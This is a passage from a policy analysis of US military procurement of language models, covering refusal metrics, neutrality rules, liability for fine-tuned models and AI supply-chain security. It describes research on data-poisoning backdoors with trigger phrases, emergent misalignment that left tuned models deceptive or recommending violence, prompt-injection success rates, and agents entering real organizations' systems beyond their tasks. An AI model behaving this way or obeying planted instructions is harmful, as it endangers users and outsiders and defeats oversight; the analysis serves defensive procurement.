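A contract that rewarded the lowest overall refusal rate would select the permissive version, which answers eight unlawful requests a week. The discriminating version refuses about 100 more requests but answers seven fewer unlawful ones. Unlawful requests are so rare that answering all of them would lower a model's overall refusal rate by only 0.2 percentage points, which a buyer would not notice from the total. A random sample of 1,000 real requests would contain only about two unlawful ones, so the lawyers have to write a separate set.

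A vendor can sometimes train a model to distinguish lawful from unlawful requests more accurately, so that it refuses fewer lawful requests without helping with more unlawful ones. A contract gives the vendor a reason to try this if payment depends on both rates.

One objection is that a military model should not refuse at all, because people, not software, are accountable for unlawful orders. FitzGerald and colleagues want "zero refusals" from closed military models but would keep safety behaviors that do not obstruct a mission. A wrong refusal can do harm. Johns and colleagues note that refusals tend to cluster around serious questions, such as when troops may engage or how they must treat detainees, and leave the user without help on those questions.

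A model often cannot determine whether a request is lawful. For example, a planner might use a list of every school within five kilometers to avoid the schools or to attack them. But some requests are clearly unlawful as written, and refusing them denies the force nothing it is entitled to. Refusal also creates a record that a supervisor can review. When a request's lawfulness is unclear, the scoring rule could accept an answer that includes a legal warning or a question about its purpose.

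### The rules on truthfulness and neutrality

The civilian side of the US government has written more about whether models are truthful and neutral than about whether they refuse requests. The rules begin with the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It directs agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" forbids slanting answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

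The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a December memorandum known as M-26-04, turns the order into contract requirements and relies on documents rather than test scores.

| Every vendor of a language model must supply | An agency may also ask for |
|---|---|
| An acceptable use policy | The system prompt, the standing instructions that shape every answer |
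| A model, system or data card, which summarizes training, known risks and test results | The types of output that filters block |
| Guidance for users, such as tutorials | Results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests |
| A way for users to report answers that violate the principles | Any training done abroad, and any changes made to satisfy foreign regulators |
| | Changes that an integrator made to another company's model |

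The optional list is useful to military buyers whatever they think of the politics. A program office that has read the system prompt and knows what the filters block can predict many refusals before testing. However, an integrator may be unable to supply these documents. The memorandum states that this depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate.

M-26-04 applies to the military departments but only encourages compliance for national security systems. It therefore probably binds the Pentagon when buying a chatbot for routine office work, but not when buying a model for a classified intelligence network, where a slanted or invented answer could do far more damage. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

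Hegseth's Department of War strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 has no such exception. It bars models with ideological "tuning" that makes them less truthful, and it gave CDAO 90 days to establish "benchmarks for model objectivity as a primary procurement criterion". That deadline passed on 9 April, and CDAO does not appear to have published any such benchmark. It may be using one privately, but vendors and the public do not know what it would measure.

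The Pentagon's guidance for its contracting staff followed on 20 October. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that John Tenaglia, who heads contracting policy, told the services and defense agencies that complying with the White House directives is mandatory. He attached three templates:

- a memorandum in which the office that needs the model selects the documents it will ask for;
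- language for the solicitation, telling vendors what to submit;
- language for the contract's statement of work.

Components may adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase. Harper describes the templates as covering documents and definitions rather than a test that a model must pass.

### The Department of Energy's version

The Department of Energy, which oversees the agency responsible for nuclear weapons, went further in May. Its letter to contracting officers, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), includes a full contract clause. The clause requires the vendor to test for systematic bias, where feasible with pairs of prompts that differ only in political slant, and to reverify compliance every year. The vendor must also give notice before changes to the model or its filters that could affect accuracy or neutrality. If the vendor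 fails to correct a material breach in the time allowed, the government may withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or record the failure in the vendor's performance history.

| | Disputed OpenAI draft | Executive order and M-26-04 | Department of Energy clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | "National security use cases" | Not defined | Test sets that the government approves |
| Scoring rule | None in the released text | None | None, though it names prompt pairs as a method |
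| Threshold | "Minimal" | None | "Material" failure, as the government reasonably determines |
| Remedy | None in the released text | Termination if the vendor will not correct the problem, with removal costs charged to the vendor | Time to correct, then withheld payment, suspension or termination |

The Energy clause is the best of the three because it provides for tests and for penalties short of termination. But it lets the official who applies it set the pass mark. It also exempts national security systems and, for now, the department's management and operating contracts.

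The clause also changes the meaning of neutrality. The executive order forbids developers to intentionally build in partisan judgments, whereas the Energy clause forbids default answers that "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", whatever anyone intended. A rule about outputs is easier to test because intent is hard to prove. But "viewpoint" is very broad. An answer that the moon landings were real disadvantages the viewpoint that they were faked, yet the truth-seeking half of the same clause requires that answer.

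### Whether neutrality can be measured

The administration argues that some models have sacrificed accuracy to a social agenda and that the government should not pay for them. The White House cites one model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders in pictures, and another that would not celebrate the achievements of white people but did so for other groups. These are reasonable examples of testable failures, because a historian can say what the founders looked like and a tester can repeat a request with only the race changed. The order lets vendors meet the neutrality principle largely by disclosing how they steer the model, so compliance does not depend entirely on a perfect measure of neutrality.

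Critics say the standard is too vague to enforce. In August, EPIC and three other civil-society groups asked GSA to drop the "ill-defined" principles from its contract terms. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had major objections to the same draft, partly over the principles. On military uses, a critic quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* agrees that models must be factually accurate, but asks what objectivity means "when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities".

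Prompt pairs can measure part of what the administration wants. Suppose a tester asks 100 pairs of questions that differ only in which party they name. The model answers both questions in 88 pairs, refuses only the one about party A in nine, and refuses only the one about party B in three. This is weak evidence of slant, because an even-handed model would produce a split at least this uneven about 15 percent of the time. A split of 90 to 30 across 1,000 pairs would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

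Equal treatment can produce false answers, though. If an analyst asks which of two navies rammed the other's ship, and only one did, a model that blames both equally is wrong. Jensen's team found a gap between the advice models gave to North Korea and to the United States. A prompt-pair test would record that gap as a large bias, even if it is realistic.

Evaluators can also score assessments of an adversary's intentions by comparing them with what happened. If a model gives each of 200 events a 70 percent chance, about 140 should occur. The events have to come after the model's training, because otherwise it may have learned the outcomes from its training data. The buyer also has to wait for the results. Targeting priorities are harder to score because they depend partly on how a commander weighs military gain against risk to troops and civilians, and no answer key exists for that judgment.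 A test can still check the facts behind a ranking.

A buyer can therefore set numerical limits on false statements and guessing, and use prompt pairs for the few political subjects its staff ask about. M-26-04 allows for this, noting that truth-seeking probably matters more than neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents. Truth-seeking probably also matters more in most military uses.

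Remedies matter more when the standard is vague. Under the GSA draft from the spring, the government could test a system for bias and truthfulness at any time without disclosing its methods, then suspend it or end the contract, according to the legal blog Subject to Inquiry (2026). The government can reasonably keep the test questions secret, but if the scoring rule is also secret, a vendor can't fix or contest a failure, and an official who dislikes a company can find a reason to fail it.

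## Who is responsible for a fine-tuned model

If a model refuses too often or misreads military jargon, the buyer can have it fine-tuned. Fine-tuning may fix that problem but cause a new one, and by then several organizations will have worked on the product. Each can blame another for the new fault unless the contract specifies who must find it, repair it and pay for it.

### Four ways to adapt a model

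An integrator can give the model standing instructions, such as "use Army abbreviations", or fine-tune it on examples of the work. The integrator can also add document retrieval, in which software searches a collection and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. Alternatively, the vendor can supply a special government version.

| Method | What changes | Who usually makes the change | How to undo it |
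|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The text that accompanies each request | Integrator or operating unit | Rewrite or delete the text |
| Document retrieval | The sources the model has in front of it | Integrator | Correct or disconnect the documents |
| Fine-tuning | The weights | Integrator, sometimes through the vendor's service | Go back to the original weights |
| Special government version | Training, filters or terms of use, as the vendor decides | Vendor | Ask the vendor for another version |

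Retrieval suits facts that change often, such as a unit's call signs, because fine-tuning would need a new round of training each time they changed. Fine-tuning is better for preferences that are hard to put into instructions, such as how a headquarters likes its summaries written.

Fine-tuning raises the hardest questions of responsibility because it changes the weights the vendor tested. Adding instructions and documents can also change a system's behavior a great deal, so the office still has to test the system. But these additions leave the vendor's model unchanged, and a tester can remove them one at a time to find the cause of a fault.

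Integrators often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power because it keeps the original weights and trains only a small add-on. The tuned model replaces a table of weights *W* with *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*, where *B* and *A* are two narrow tables, *r* is their width and α sets the strength of the change. If *W* has 2,048 rows and columns, it holds about 4.2 million numbers, while an add-on of width 16 has only about 66,000. Even an add-on this small can have large effects. It is a separate file, so an office that also has the original weights can remove it and compare the model with and without it.

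### Side effects of fine-tuning

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that even harmless training examples can weaken the safety training that leads a model to refuse dangerous requests. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites their work and later studies for the finding that 100 such examples can severely damage it. Software that screens training data for toxic content won't prevent this, because the examples contain nothing toxic.

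In 2025, researchers reported an effect they call emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was fine-tuned to write insecure code and then behaved badly on questions unrelated to code. For instance, it recommended violence as a way to make quick money. The original experiment used 6,000 examples, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 others. The lower figure is probably the better guide, because the team committed to those 48 questions in advance.

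When the team presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The model apparently learned from what the examples implied about the author's intentions, not just from the code. Military data includes plenty of lawful deception, such as decoys and false radio traffic, and the experiments don't show whether training on it would affect a model as the insecure code did or as the security course did.

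The choice of base model makes an enormous difference. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on the same 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They tested each model for eight kinds of bad behavior before and after, leaving out questions from the field it had been tuned on. If a model misbehaves at rate *r* before tuning and *r*′ after, its score is (*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*). Zero means no change, and 1 means that the model now misbehaves every time. These are five of the models:

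| Model | Overall score | Deception | Hallucination | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.730 | 0.643 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.406 | 0.275 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.200 | 0.083 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

Model size did not predict vulnerability. Some of Ministral's score may reflect lost competence, since it also dropped nearly seven points on tests of ability. Qwen may have been immune because the add-on reached only part of its unusual design. The team ran each combination once, so a repeat could shift the scores.

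A tuned model can have a serious problem despite a low overall score. Gemma-4-31B looks almost unaffected overall, but its deception score of 0.425 would mean a rise from, say, 60 to 77 percent of test responses. The original study's eight questions can miss such changes. Models tuned on insecure code scored zero on them on average, even though their discrimination score had risen by 0.18. An office that accepts a tuned model based on one overall safety score may therefore miss the behavior it cares about most.

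All 13 datasets were chosen for their bad effects, and few integrators would train a military model on deliberately bad advice. When Domingues and colleagues tuned models on the same prompts with good answers, the scores stayed near zero. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had suggested that a little corrective training quickly repairs a misaligned model, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for response length. An integrator's assurance that a few good examples fixed the problem therefore needs its own test.

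Ordinary tuning seems to do less harm. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) describes tuning three small models on healthcare, legal and financial data in 216 runs. Gemma-2 2B lost about six points on a truthfulness test after healthcare or financial tuning, while Llama 3.2 1B gained about two after legal or financial tuning. In the models that already had safety training, compliance with harmful requests rose by an average of 3.3 points.

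None of the methods Paramkusham tried for preserving safety reduced that compliance. Mixing safety examples into the training data raised it by 9.6 points on average and by 45 in the worst case. A contract should therefore require test results rather than a particular "safety-preserving" technique. Paramkusham also found that the scoring software had missed refusals typed with curly apostrophes, which made one model's compliance appear several times higher than it was. An office could easily blame an integrator for a scoring error like this.

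### Models tuned for military work

The fullest public account of a military fine-tune comes from EdgeRunner AI, a company that sells one and that also produced the study of refusals among veterans' queries. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis et al., 2025) describes a model that can run on a laptop without a network connection. The company started from gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, and trained it on 1.6 million records that other language models had written from military documents.

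The team compared EdgeRunner 20B with GPT-5 on four military tests, each at three levels of reasoning effort. EdgeRunner 20B did significantly better in three of the 12 comparisons and significantly worse in two, with no significant difference in the other seven. The team calls the overall result parity, but a tie on a small test is weak evidence that two models are equally good. For example, EdgeRunner 20B made 39 percent more errors than GPT-5 on the 142 cybersecurity questions at medium effort, and the test was too small to show whether the difference was real.

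The team also checked for side effects by running the original and tuned models on six public tests at three effort levels. Only one of the 18 comparisons showed a significant decline, on school mathematics at low effort, where errors rose by about 29 percent. This is good evidence that tuning need not ruin a model's general abilities. A buyer would also need to know whether the model became more deceptive or more willing to help with harmful requests, which none of the six tests measures.

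In one of the paper's less successful series of runs, raising the learning rate tenfold more than quadrupled the errors on infantry questions. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. A record of the training data alone would not explain that failure, so the integrator has to record its training settings as well.

The Army has modified a language model itself. Its TRACLM project trained a military model on unclassified documents and built benchmark tasks for it, according to FitzGerald and colleagues. A government team that tunes an open-weight model itself has the data and the weights, and it alone is responsible for the tuning.

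Claude Gov, by contrast, is a special version made by the vendor itself. Anthropic named it among the products it would bring to its 2025 prototype agreement. Trope notes in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that its safeguards, unlike those of the civilian models, allow it to analyze documents marked "Top Secret". A buyer should ask for test results on that exact version, since results for the public Claude come from a different product.

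OpenAI may have a similar role. The Intercept published a disputed draft of its prototype agreement, under which the company would test, evaluate and refine its own "Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". If the final contract is similar, the Pentagon needs its own tests, because OpenAI would be testing its own changes to the model.

### Dividing the work

The table below is one workable division of responsibility for a model that an integrator has tuned.

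| Duty | Vendor | Integrator | Program office | Operating unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Discloses known hazards of tuning its model | Selects and documents the data | Approves the sources | Supplies examples and points out bad ones |
| Testing after tuning | Hands over its own tests and original results | Tests the model before and after tuning | Runs hidden tests, then accepts or rejects the model | Provides ordinary users for operational tests |
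| Recording versions | Gives each base version a fixed identifier | Records the data, settings and weights behind each tuned version | Keeps the master record | Notes which version it used for which task |
| Fixing faults | Fixes those already present in the base model | Fixes those that tuning introduced | Decides whether to suspend the system | Reports faults and stops relying on affected output |
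| Answering for harm | Pays for defects it concealed or promised to prevent | Pays for harm caused by its changes | Answers for approving the system | Answers for how it used the output |

If four parties share a duty equally, they may all neglect it, so the contract should name one lead for each duty. The integrator is the natural lead for choosing data and recording versions because it does that work. The program office should lead on testing, since the integrator has an interest in passing. The integrator should act first on repairs, even when the cause is uncertain, because a headquarters with a broken tool can't wait for two companies to settle who is at fault.

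Responsibility for harm differs from the other duties because a contract can only settle who pays whom, and cannot transfer a commander's duties under the law of war to a company. But the commander should not carry all the blame for a fault that no user could have seen.

### A model tuned on reports the vendor may not see

Suppose an integrator fine-tunes an open-weight model to summarize a brigade's patrol reports. The training data is 8,000 old reports, classified secret, and the summaries staff officers wrote at the time. The model vendor's engineers have no clearance, so they can't see the reports or the outputs.

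The program office holds back another 5,000 reports and runs both versions on them. The original model misses an enemy contact in 25 reports and the tuned one in four, which is few enough to support the brigade's limit of one in 500. But the tuned model also drops qualifiers such as "possibly" from 150 summaries, compared with 20 for the original. The integrator rereads its training data and finds that the officers had often cut those words to save space, a habit the model learned from them.

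The comparison shows, without any help from the vendor, that most of the fault lies in the tuning. The integrator removes the faulty summaries from the training data, tunes the model again and gives the new version its own number. The program office then repeats the whole test on fresh reports, because the repair could have caused the model to miss contacts again.

The vendor is responsible for fixing the 20 cases in the original model, but it is not allowed to read them. The integrator can write invented reports that trigger the same error, have a security officer confirm that they reveal nothing classified, and send them to the vendor. The vendor can also supply tests for the integrator to run inside the classified network, with the integrator reporting back only the number of failures. Some faults will appear only with the real reports, so the vendor also needs at least one engineer with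 a security clearance.

Suppose nobody ran the comparison and a patrol walked into an ambush because a summary changed "possibly abandoned" to "abandoned". If the integrator knew about the missing qualifiers and said nothing, it should bear most of the responsibility. If it reported them and the program office approved the model anyway, the office should be responsible for that decision. If the rules required the analyst to check the original report, the unit has to explain why the analyst didn't or had no time to.

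### Vendor engineers inside the command

Companies can already work around the clearance problem by using cleared staff. The Intercept reported that OpenAI may place engineers inside military commands to help government staff install and use its models. OpenAI says that these engineers have clearances and that cleared safety researchers will help improve the systems over time.

A vendor's engineer in the headquarters can see a failure as it happens and may know at once whether the model, the instructions or the search tool caused it. A vendor with staff there will also find it harder to claim, as Amodei did after the strike on Minab, that it doesn't know how the military uses its model.

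It is less clear who modified the system when the vendor embeds an engineer with the customer. If an officer asks the engineer to make the tool less cautious and the engineer rewrites its instructions, the officer will regard the change as the vendor's work, while the vendor will say that it followed the customer's request. The contract should treat the engineer's changes as the vendor's and bar the engineer from altering a fielded system without a named official's approval. In an emergency, the watch officer could give that approval, with the change entered in the version record before the shift ends.

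Embedded engineers also learn a lot about what the model gets wrong on military tasks, and they could use that knowledge to improve a commercial product without copying any documents. The Pentagon may welcome this, since it wants better models. All four of the 2025 prototype agreements call for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas such as intelligence analysis and autonomous systems. Contracts should therefore specify which lessons and data the company may take back for its own use.

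### Rights to data and weights

A buyer that cannot keep or rebuild a tuned model depends on the company that made it. Trope recalls a 2006 GAO report on the same problem with aircraft. The Air Force wanted its own depots to be able to maintain the C-17 transport, but it had not bought the rights to the technical data, and some suppliers refused to provide what it needed.

The Pentagon tried to avoid a repeat with an August 2025 guide to intellectual property in AI programs. According to Trope, the guide mentions retraining nine times in 15 pages and tells programs to plan how they will secure rights to training data, model weights and documentation. But it does not settle who will do the retraining. A vendor may refuse to let anyone else retrain its most valuable product, or charge heavily for permission.

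Vendors also have a nonfinancial reason to restrict retraining. Trope points out that someone could retrain a reconnaissance aid to pick targets, defeating a limit the vendor had negotiated. He expects some developers not to bid if the Pentagon refuses such limits. A contract could reduce the conflict by listing the purposes for which the government may retrain the model and requiring a new agreement for others, but such a list is hard to negotiate because the Pentagon insists on being allowed any lawful use.

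The contract has to define "model weights" and "training data" because the main US intellectual-property statutes do not, as Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* observes. *DoD Releases Long Awaited Intellectual Property Guidebook for Acquisition* lists the Pentagon's standard levels of license, which include unlimited, government purpose and restricted rights. Government purpose rights would generally suit a tuned model, since they let the government give it to another contractor for government work but not for commercial sale. If the office uses an other transaction agreement, it has to write these levels into the agreement.

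For the summarizer, the brigade's program office would need:

- the 8,000 training examples in their final form, with the integrator's corrections;
- the test reports, answer key and scoring software;
- the tuned weights or add-on, with the settings used to produce them;
- the right to run the base model for as long as it uses the add-on;
- permission to give all of this to a replacement integrator.

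The right to run the base model is easy to overlook. An add-on is useless without the weights it was trained to modify, so a government that owns the add-on to a closed model may be unable to use it. The training and test data are more useful in the long run, because another company can use them to tune a different model. DAU's *Software Acquisition*, guidance from the Pentagon's acquisition university, already tells program managers to plan deliveries so that software can pass to another contractor or to the government. DoD's *Intellectual Property Cadre* can help small offices negotiate special licenses and draft terms.

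The buyer also needs protection against reuse of its data. In a government-wide agreement that took effect in October 2026, OpenAI says it does not train its models on ChatGPT Enterprise customers' inputs or outputs. GSA says the agreement also includes the agency's own AI terms to safeguard government data. A promise about inputs and outputs helps, but it may not cover the benchmark datasets that the 2025 prototype agreements let the Pentagon share, or the records an integrator creates during tuning. The Intercept's account of those agreements mentions no clause on who owns tuned weights, though the government redacted much of the text.

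Training data written by models needs particular care, even when nobody has deliberately poisoned it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. Another model became misaligned after training on them, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The experiment was artificial, but it shows that reading or filtering the data may not catch the problem. An integrator that uses models to write its examples, as EdgeRunner did, should at least record which model wrote them.

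### Does whoever modifies the model answer for it?

Instead of a table of duties, buyers might prefer a simpler rule that makes whoever modifies the model responsible for it. The modifier chose the data, can test the model before and after, and is the last party able to hold back a bad version. The rule also keeps vendors from being held responsible for changes they never saw. Domingues and colleagues' experiment with good answers supports the rule, since the damage came from the answers used in tuning and not from tuning itself.

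But the same experiments show how much depends on the base model. Identical data badly damaged Ministral but did not affect Qwen, and an integrator could not have predicted this from the data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the problem to a pattern of internal activity, linked to bad behavior, that exists in the model before tuning. Suppressing this pattern during tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly found that a model's internal activity before tuning helps to predict how well-behaved its answers will be afterwards. This evidence suggests that a vendor can sell a model with a hidden weakness that the integrator's tuning then triggers.

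The integrator usually has no access to the base model's training record, so it seems unfair to hold it responsible for such a weakness. It can partly protect itself, without knowing how the vendor trained the models, by tuning two or three candidates on a small sample of the data and comparing the side effects before choosing one. For a closed model, though, only the vendor can inspect the internal activity, so the vendor should have to disclose what it knows about the effects of tuning. Warning the integrator fulfills the vendor's responsibility, but a vendor that knew and said nothing should share the cost.

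The rule also lets vendors avoid responsibility too easily. If an integrator takes a model that already invents unit names and fine-tunes it on 100 harmless examples, the vendor could disclaim all responsibility for the model. Running the original weights on the same task would show that the fault predates the fine-tuning, so the buyer should insist on keeping a copy of those weights or access to them.

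A vendor's update can also undo the integrator's work. An add-on trained for one set of weights may behave differently on the next, and nobody has tested the combination. Even if the weights stay the same, a new filter can block answers the tuned model was meant to give. OpenAI, for instance, can update the classifiers it runs on classified networks. If the rule applies to everyone, the vendor becomes the latest modifier and is responsible for what its update broke. The vendor would have to announce the update and keep the old version running until someone has retested the tuned system.

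A program office can also be responsible for a modification. If it orders an integrator to reduce refusals and the model starts helping with unlawful requests, the integrator did what the contract required. The integrator should have to warn the office of the side effects it found, but the office is responsible for ordering the change.

A rule for assigning responsibility works best if each party answers for the effects of its own changes, and the vendor also answers for faults in the original model and hazards it concealed. Some faults will still be impossible to trace to one party, for instance when a weakness in the base model combines with a gap in the fine-tuning data. The contract can set a default for those cases, such as splitting repair costs evenly between vendor and integrator. Each would then have a reason to keep records that could prove a fault was not its own.

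## Security and the origin of models and data

Provenance is the record of where a model, its training data and its software came from, and who changed them. An integrator keeps part of this record when it notes which base model it tuned, on which data and with which settings. The record helps a buyer trace accidental faults and defend against sabotage.

### Where a model came from and where it runs

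Provenance is separate from network security. A headquarters with excellent access controls on its network might still run a model that a technician downloaded from an impostor's page. Another might run a genuine model on a network where any clerk can copy the log of everyone's questions.

Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* describes a fake OpenAI project that became popular on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. The outlet notes that such sites grew out of academic publishing, which valued easy sharing, and that they check uploads less thoroughly than phone app stores do.

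An authority to operate covers the network better than the model's origin because assessors can check who can log in to a network, whether its software is up to date and where its data goes. They can also use a checksum, a short code computed from a file, to confirm that the weights on the server are the ones the vendor shipped. But a checksum doesn't show how the vendor trained those weights, and nobody can tell what a model will do by reading billions of numbers. The official who signs the authorization can accept the remaining risk in writing but has little evidence of how large it is.

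### Threats particular to language models

An attacker can tamper with training data by publishing text that a developer later collects from the web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 planted documents were enough at every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. An attacker may therefore need only a fixed number of documents, however much text the developer collects. Gibberish is a crude effect and these models were small, so it is uncertain whether 250 documents would be enough to plant a subtler behavior in a leading model.

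The experiment also shows why hidden behavior in downloaded weights is hard to find. The poisoned models worked normally until the phrase appeared, so a program office could run 1,500 ordinary patrol reports through one without seeing a failure. Malicious code in a model file is easier to guard against, since scanners can look for it and some newer file formats hold only numbers.

Prompt injection, the planting of hostile instructions in documents, works because a model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text. It may follow a sentence in a captured letter as if the user had written it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public contest in which people made 1.8 million attempts to make 22 AI agents break their rules. More than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. If an enemy planted 100 such documents and each had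 an independent one-in-30 chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 97 percent. Newer models may resist better, but attackers can keep trying, so it is safer to limit what an agent may do after it has read text from outside.

Sensitive data can leak when a user types it into a service that stores it, or when a search tool retrieves a file that the user has no right to see. A model can also reproduce its training data. Cooper and colleagues found in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of some famous books, though it retained little of most others. A patrol report may be less likely to be memorized, because it would probably appear only once in a training set, while famous books appear many times on the web. Even so, a force should give weights tuned on secret reports the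 same classification as the reports.

An agent can also cause a breach without any attacker, by going beyond its task. In July 2026, Anthropic found that Claude had entered real organizations' systems in six of 141,006 test runs. OpenAI's models had already broken into another company during a separate test.

### What Congress ordered and what has appeared

The defense authorization act that became law on 18 December 2025 covers most of these threats. Its first relevant section, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), requires a Department-wide security policy covering tampering, data leakage, prompt injection, supply-chain attacks, model extraction (copying a model by querying it) and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat its safety training). Every threat on the list involves somebody attacking or misusing the model. The list does not mention agents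 that attack outsiders, but it is introduced by the word "including", so the policy could also cover them.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, requires a framework of cyber and physical security standards for contractors, which the Pentagon must then impose through its procurement rules or "other similar action". Contractors that hold the most capable systems must protect them about as well as the government protects national security systems.

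| Requirement | Due | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1512: security policy for all the Department's AI | 16 June 2026 | No published policy apparent |
| Section 1512: report to the armed services committees on current practice | 31 August 2026 | Still owed in early August; no published report apparent |
| Section 1513: framework and contract rules | No date | Neither apparent |
| Section 1513: status update to Congress | 16 June 2026 | No published update apparent |

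The Pentagon may have met these deadlines without any public record, because the act does not require it to publish anything. The only dated evidence is a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, which noted three weeks before the August deadline that the report was still outstanding. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, describes guidance that took effect on 8 September, but it concerns people who use AI to write software, so it is not obviously the policy that section 1512 requires.

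Congress wanted the section 1513 framework to build on existing ones, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks how contractors protect sensitive unclassified information. But on 13 July the Pentagon suspended the certification program's second phase, due in November. The Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) then told contracting officers to amend solicitations and contracts to match. Buyers may still ask contractors to assess themselves, and contractors still have to follow the underlying federal standard. But a vendor that assesses its own security has the same conflict of interest as one that forecasts its own risks.

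Lawfare expects the section 1513 standards to become requirements in all relevant procurement contracts. Their reach will depend on the drafting. The section covers any "contract or other agreement", but if the Pentagon only amends its procurement regulation, the requirements could miss companies that work under other transaction agreements, including some that hold the most valuable model weights. Integrators' contracts would also have to pass the standards on to the developers that supply the models.

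Two other measures may fill some gaps. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA's buyers can use its new AI clause immediately. The draft clause included security and disclosure duties, as Subject to Inquiry explained in the spring. Because GSA is a civilian agency, the clause would apply to the Pentagon mainly when it orders through GSA. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports on an October bill, not yet law, that would require large AI contractors to report more to the Pentagon.

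### The ban on DeepSeek

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532* (AGORA) gave the Pentagon 30 days to order the removal of AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or any firm that High Flyer owns, funds, supports or holds at least 20 percent of. It also bars contractors from using such AI to perform a defense contract. The section is much narrower than a ban on Chinese AI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6604* (AGORA) places a similar prohibition on the intelligence agencies.

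For other companies based in China or on certain government lists, the act only requires the Secretary to consider issuing guidance that excludes their models. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is one such company. The Office of the Assistant Secretary's July memorandum directs contracting officers to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company for all purposes except one prohibition that a court had temporarily lifted. But section 1532 bars Qwen only if the Secretary has issued guidance that covers it, so a program office has to check whether such guidance exists.

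The Secretary may waive the ban case by case on four grounds:

- scientifically valid research;
- evaluation, training, testing or other analysis for national security;
- counterterrorism, counterintelligence or "other operational military activities";
- "mission critical functions".

The first two are sensible because a force needs to study the models its adversaries may use. The others could cover almost anything a force does. The Secretary must take whatever steps he "considers necessary" to reduce the risk, but the section does not require him to tell Congress about a waiver.

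The law firm Freshfields warns that contractors will need to investigate a model's origins and ownership to comply. This can be difficult. For example, an American startup might fine-tune DeepSeek's open weights and sell the result under its own name. The act bans AI "developed by" DeepSeek and any "successor" to it, and a cautious lawyer would say the startup's product still contains DeepSeek's work. It is much less clear whether the ban covers a model trained from scratch on text generated by DeepSeek's model.

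Testing is very bad at finding secret triggers, so a buyer has to rely partly on who had the opportunity and motive to plant one. That makes banning models by origin defensible for sensitive systems. But the ban is a blunt measure that may exclude a Chinese company's model with no hidden behavior and allow an American one that learned a hidden behavior from 250 poisoned web pages. Buyers still need to check the models it allows.

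### The AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials is a list of a model's components and data sources. It extends the software bill of materials, which lists the ready-made code inside a program. For the brigade's patrol-report summarizer, it would list the base model and its exact version, the 8,000 reports used to tune it, any other model that wrote or cleaned the examples, the add-on, and the search software, with a checksum for every file.

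The list is most useful when a component turns out to be bad, because the office can look up which systems contain it. In March, for example, after Anthropic was designated a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon ordered commanders to remove the company's products within 180 days, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. To comply, they first had to find every place where Claude was running, including inside integrators' products.

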